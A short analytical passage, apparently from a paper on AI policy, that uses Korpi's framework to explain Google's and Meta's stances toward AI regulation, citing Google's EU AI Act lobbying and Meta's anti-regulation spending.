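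Google has mostly opposed new regulators and accepted rules once they existed. It signed the EU code after the AI Act had become law, which makes it a consenter in Korpi's terms. According to Yew and Judge, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the act during drafting, arguing that such software is critical to AI innovation. The reluctance of such a large company, here and over licensing in 2023, counts against exclusion as a general explanation.

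Meta's behavior is the easiest to explain. It joined the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 but has resisted most binding rules since. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* counted thirty Meta lobbyists and called the company an anti-regulation advocate. Because Meta had released its models openly, it had more to lose from strict rules than its closed competitors did. Its spending on state elections also suggests that it didn't expect such rules to protect it from competition.
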